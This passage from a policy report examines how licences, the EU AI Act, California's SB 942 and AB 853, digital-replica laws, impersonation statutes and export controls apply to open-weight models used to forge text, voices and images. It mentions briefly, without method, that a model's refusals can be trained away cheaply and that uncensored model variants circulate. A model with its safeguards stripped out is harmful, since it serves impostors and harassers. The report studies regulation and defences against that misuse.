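The licence for Stable Diffusion 2, an open image model, forbids using it to defame or harass people, or to spread verifiably false information in order to harm them. Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had gone to court over its terms. They consider open image models a perfect test case for doing so, because many people have plainly broken the terms by making sexual images without consent. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the owners of websites that misused open models, but as a public prosecutor enforcing the law rather than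 a licence.

Cost doesn't fully explain why developers don't sue, since some are among the world's largest companies. Henderson and Lemley see a deeper problem, which is that it is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights. A copyright licence works because copying would otherwise be illegal. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on contract law.

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose Anna accepts a developer's terms, downloads a model and passes a copy to Ben, who uses it to imitate his former boss. The developer may have a contract claim against Anna, but generally not against Ben, who never agreed to the terms. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material copyright doesn't protect. The developer would also first have to discover what Ben was doing on his own computer.

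Henderson and Lemley don't think every licence term should be enforceable. Such terms can discourage honest research and restrict competition, and they let private companies decide which uses are acceptable. They would prefer legislators to prohibit harmful uses directly.

### The European rules on marking and deepfakes

The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition does not cover text, so a forged email in a colleague's style is not a deepfake under the Act.

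Text falls under other parts of Article 50, which sets the Act's transparency duties. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote are exempt. People must also be told that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. This rule would cover a political chatbot such as Dean.Bot.

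Under EU law, anyone who professionally publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. CopyCop's articles would seem to need a disclosure, since its operators evidently didn't review them closely enough to delete the model's comments, but EU regulators have little power over a website run from Moscow.

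Article 50 also applies to open-source systems. But the Act treats a model as a component of an AI system, so the duty to mark output falls more clearly on a company that builds a chatbot than on someone who uploads only model weights. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run the weights themselves can also avoid or remove such marks. Because the Act exempts personal use, an impostor working from home may be committing fraud but probably isn't breaking the labelling rules.

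The Act also sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, including some for people who modify them. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a person who modifies a model becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Their duties then cover only the modification.

Hardly any personal model would come near that limit. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation in the same model, so the limit of one third is equivalent to training on about 5 trillion tokens. Seventy-five emails might contain 20,000 tokens, or 200,000 if the training program goes through them ten times. Even the larger figure is about 25 million times smaller than the limit. Removing a model's refusals also takes relatively little training, so the amount of computation is a poor guide to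 how much more harmful a model has become.

### California's rules for developers and hosting sites

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It covers the images, video and audio they create, but not text. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in this content that identifies the provider and the system, not the user. They must also offer users a visible label and supply a free detection tool.

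The Act also requires a provider that licenses its system to others to bind them by contract to keep the disclosure working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, as Henderson and Lemley describe, and the licensee must stop using the system. This could be effective for a company that sells an image service. For a downloaded model, however, revoking the licence does not remove the file, and the legal weaknesses of licences remain.

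AB 853, passed in 2025, postponed these duties to August 2, 2026. From January 1, 2027, it also bars hosting sites from knowingly offering Californians a generative AI system for download if the system doesn't add the required disclosures. This could greatly affect image models on Hugging Face, depending on what counts as knowing. The ban presumably won't cover models that only write text, because SB 942 doesn't require anyone to mark text.

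### Digital replicas and impersonation

Laws on digital replicas mostly protect a person's face and voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers voices, including simulated ones, and applies to tools whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. California passed two laws the same year. One restricts contracts that allow replicas of performers, and the other restricts replicas of dead celebrities in films and recordings. Both define a replica by voice or visual likeness. The federal NO FAKES Act, as introduced in 2025, used a similar definition.

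None of these definitions includes writing style. Copyright doesn't generally protect style either, though it can protect the particular letters or books used for training. A company that sold a chatbot under a famous host's name without permission could still be liable, because California's older publicity law protects names as well as faces and voices. Private individuals have less use for that law, since it concerns products and advertising.

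The most useful law against forged emails may be California's ban on online impersonation, in force since 2011. The law makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online, without their consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. It covers email and applies whether the impostor used an open-weight model, a closed chatbot or no AI at all.

| Rule | Does it cover text? | Does it protect a writing style? | Does it reach a model run at home? |
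|---|---|---|---|
| EU deepfake label | No | No | Not for purely personal use |
| EU marking of AI output | Yes | No, it marks all AI text alike | It binds the system's provider, not a private user |
| EU label on public-interest text | Yes, without human review and editorial responsibility | No | Not for purely personal use |
| California SB 942 | No | No | Only through licence terms |
| California AB 853, hosting duty | Probably not | No | It restricts the download, not the use |
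| Tennessee ELVIS Act | No, apart from names | No | Yes, for voices and likenesses |
| California impersonation law | Yes | Only as part of a harmful impersonation | Yes |

The last rule still requires the police or the victim to find the impostor, but it does not require proof that a machine wrote the message. It also does not restrict parody or openly labelled imitations. It is a reasonable model for legislators who want to protect people from imitated writing. A property right in style would be much broader and could threaten human pastiche.

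### Export controls

Governments can restrict exports of technology to particular countries, but this is difficult once anybody can download the technology. American export rules generally don't cover published information. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, and explicitly exempted published weights. It abandoned the rule that May.

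A government could try to control powerful models before their release. Such controls might matter for dangerous chemistry or cyberattacks, but they would be poorly suited to impersonation, which needs only a modest model and often involves a victim and an impostor in the same town.

### Tracing, open research and anonymity

Stricter identity checks would make hosting sites more useful to investigators. If every uploader had to show a passport, the makers of uncensored models could no longer hide their identities behind usernames. Some would stop publishing, and others would move to a site that didn't require identification.

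Much of the burden of access checks would fall on honest users. A student with no institutional email address might not get manual approval, and a researcher testing a company's safeguards might not want the company to know. Hackers could also steal the lists of users' names, and governments could demand them.

If a site had to record who made its models, a satirist in China could face serious consequences for making one of the singing models of Xi Jinping. In 1995, the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because authors may have good reason to fear retaliation. A rule that tied every AI-written text to a named person would raise similar objections, and it would burden people who use a model only to correct their grammar.

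Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argues against treating openness as all or nothing, and Z.ai took a middle course by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's servers, and Z.ai released the weights only after safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders time to prepare but didn't stop people from making uncensored versions afterwards.

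A site could ask anyone uploading a model of a real person to confirm that the person has consented, and disclose the uploader's identity only under a court order. Parody of public figures would need an exception. These rules would interfere much less with research than identity checks on every download, since few studies need a public model of a private individual. But an uploader could lie, and nobody can reliably recognise a person from a text adapter's weights, so the site would often have to wait until the victim found the model and complained.
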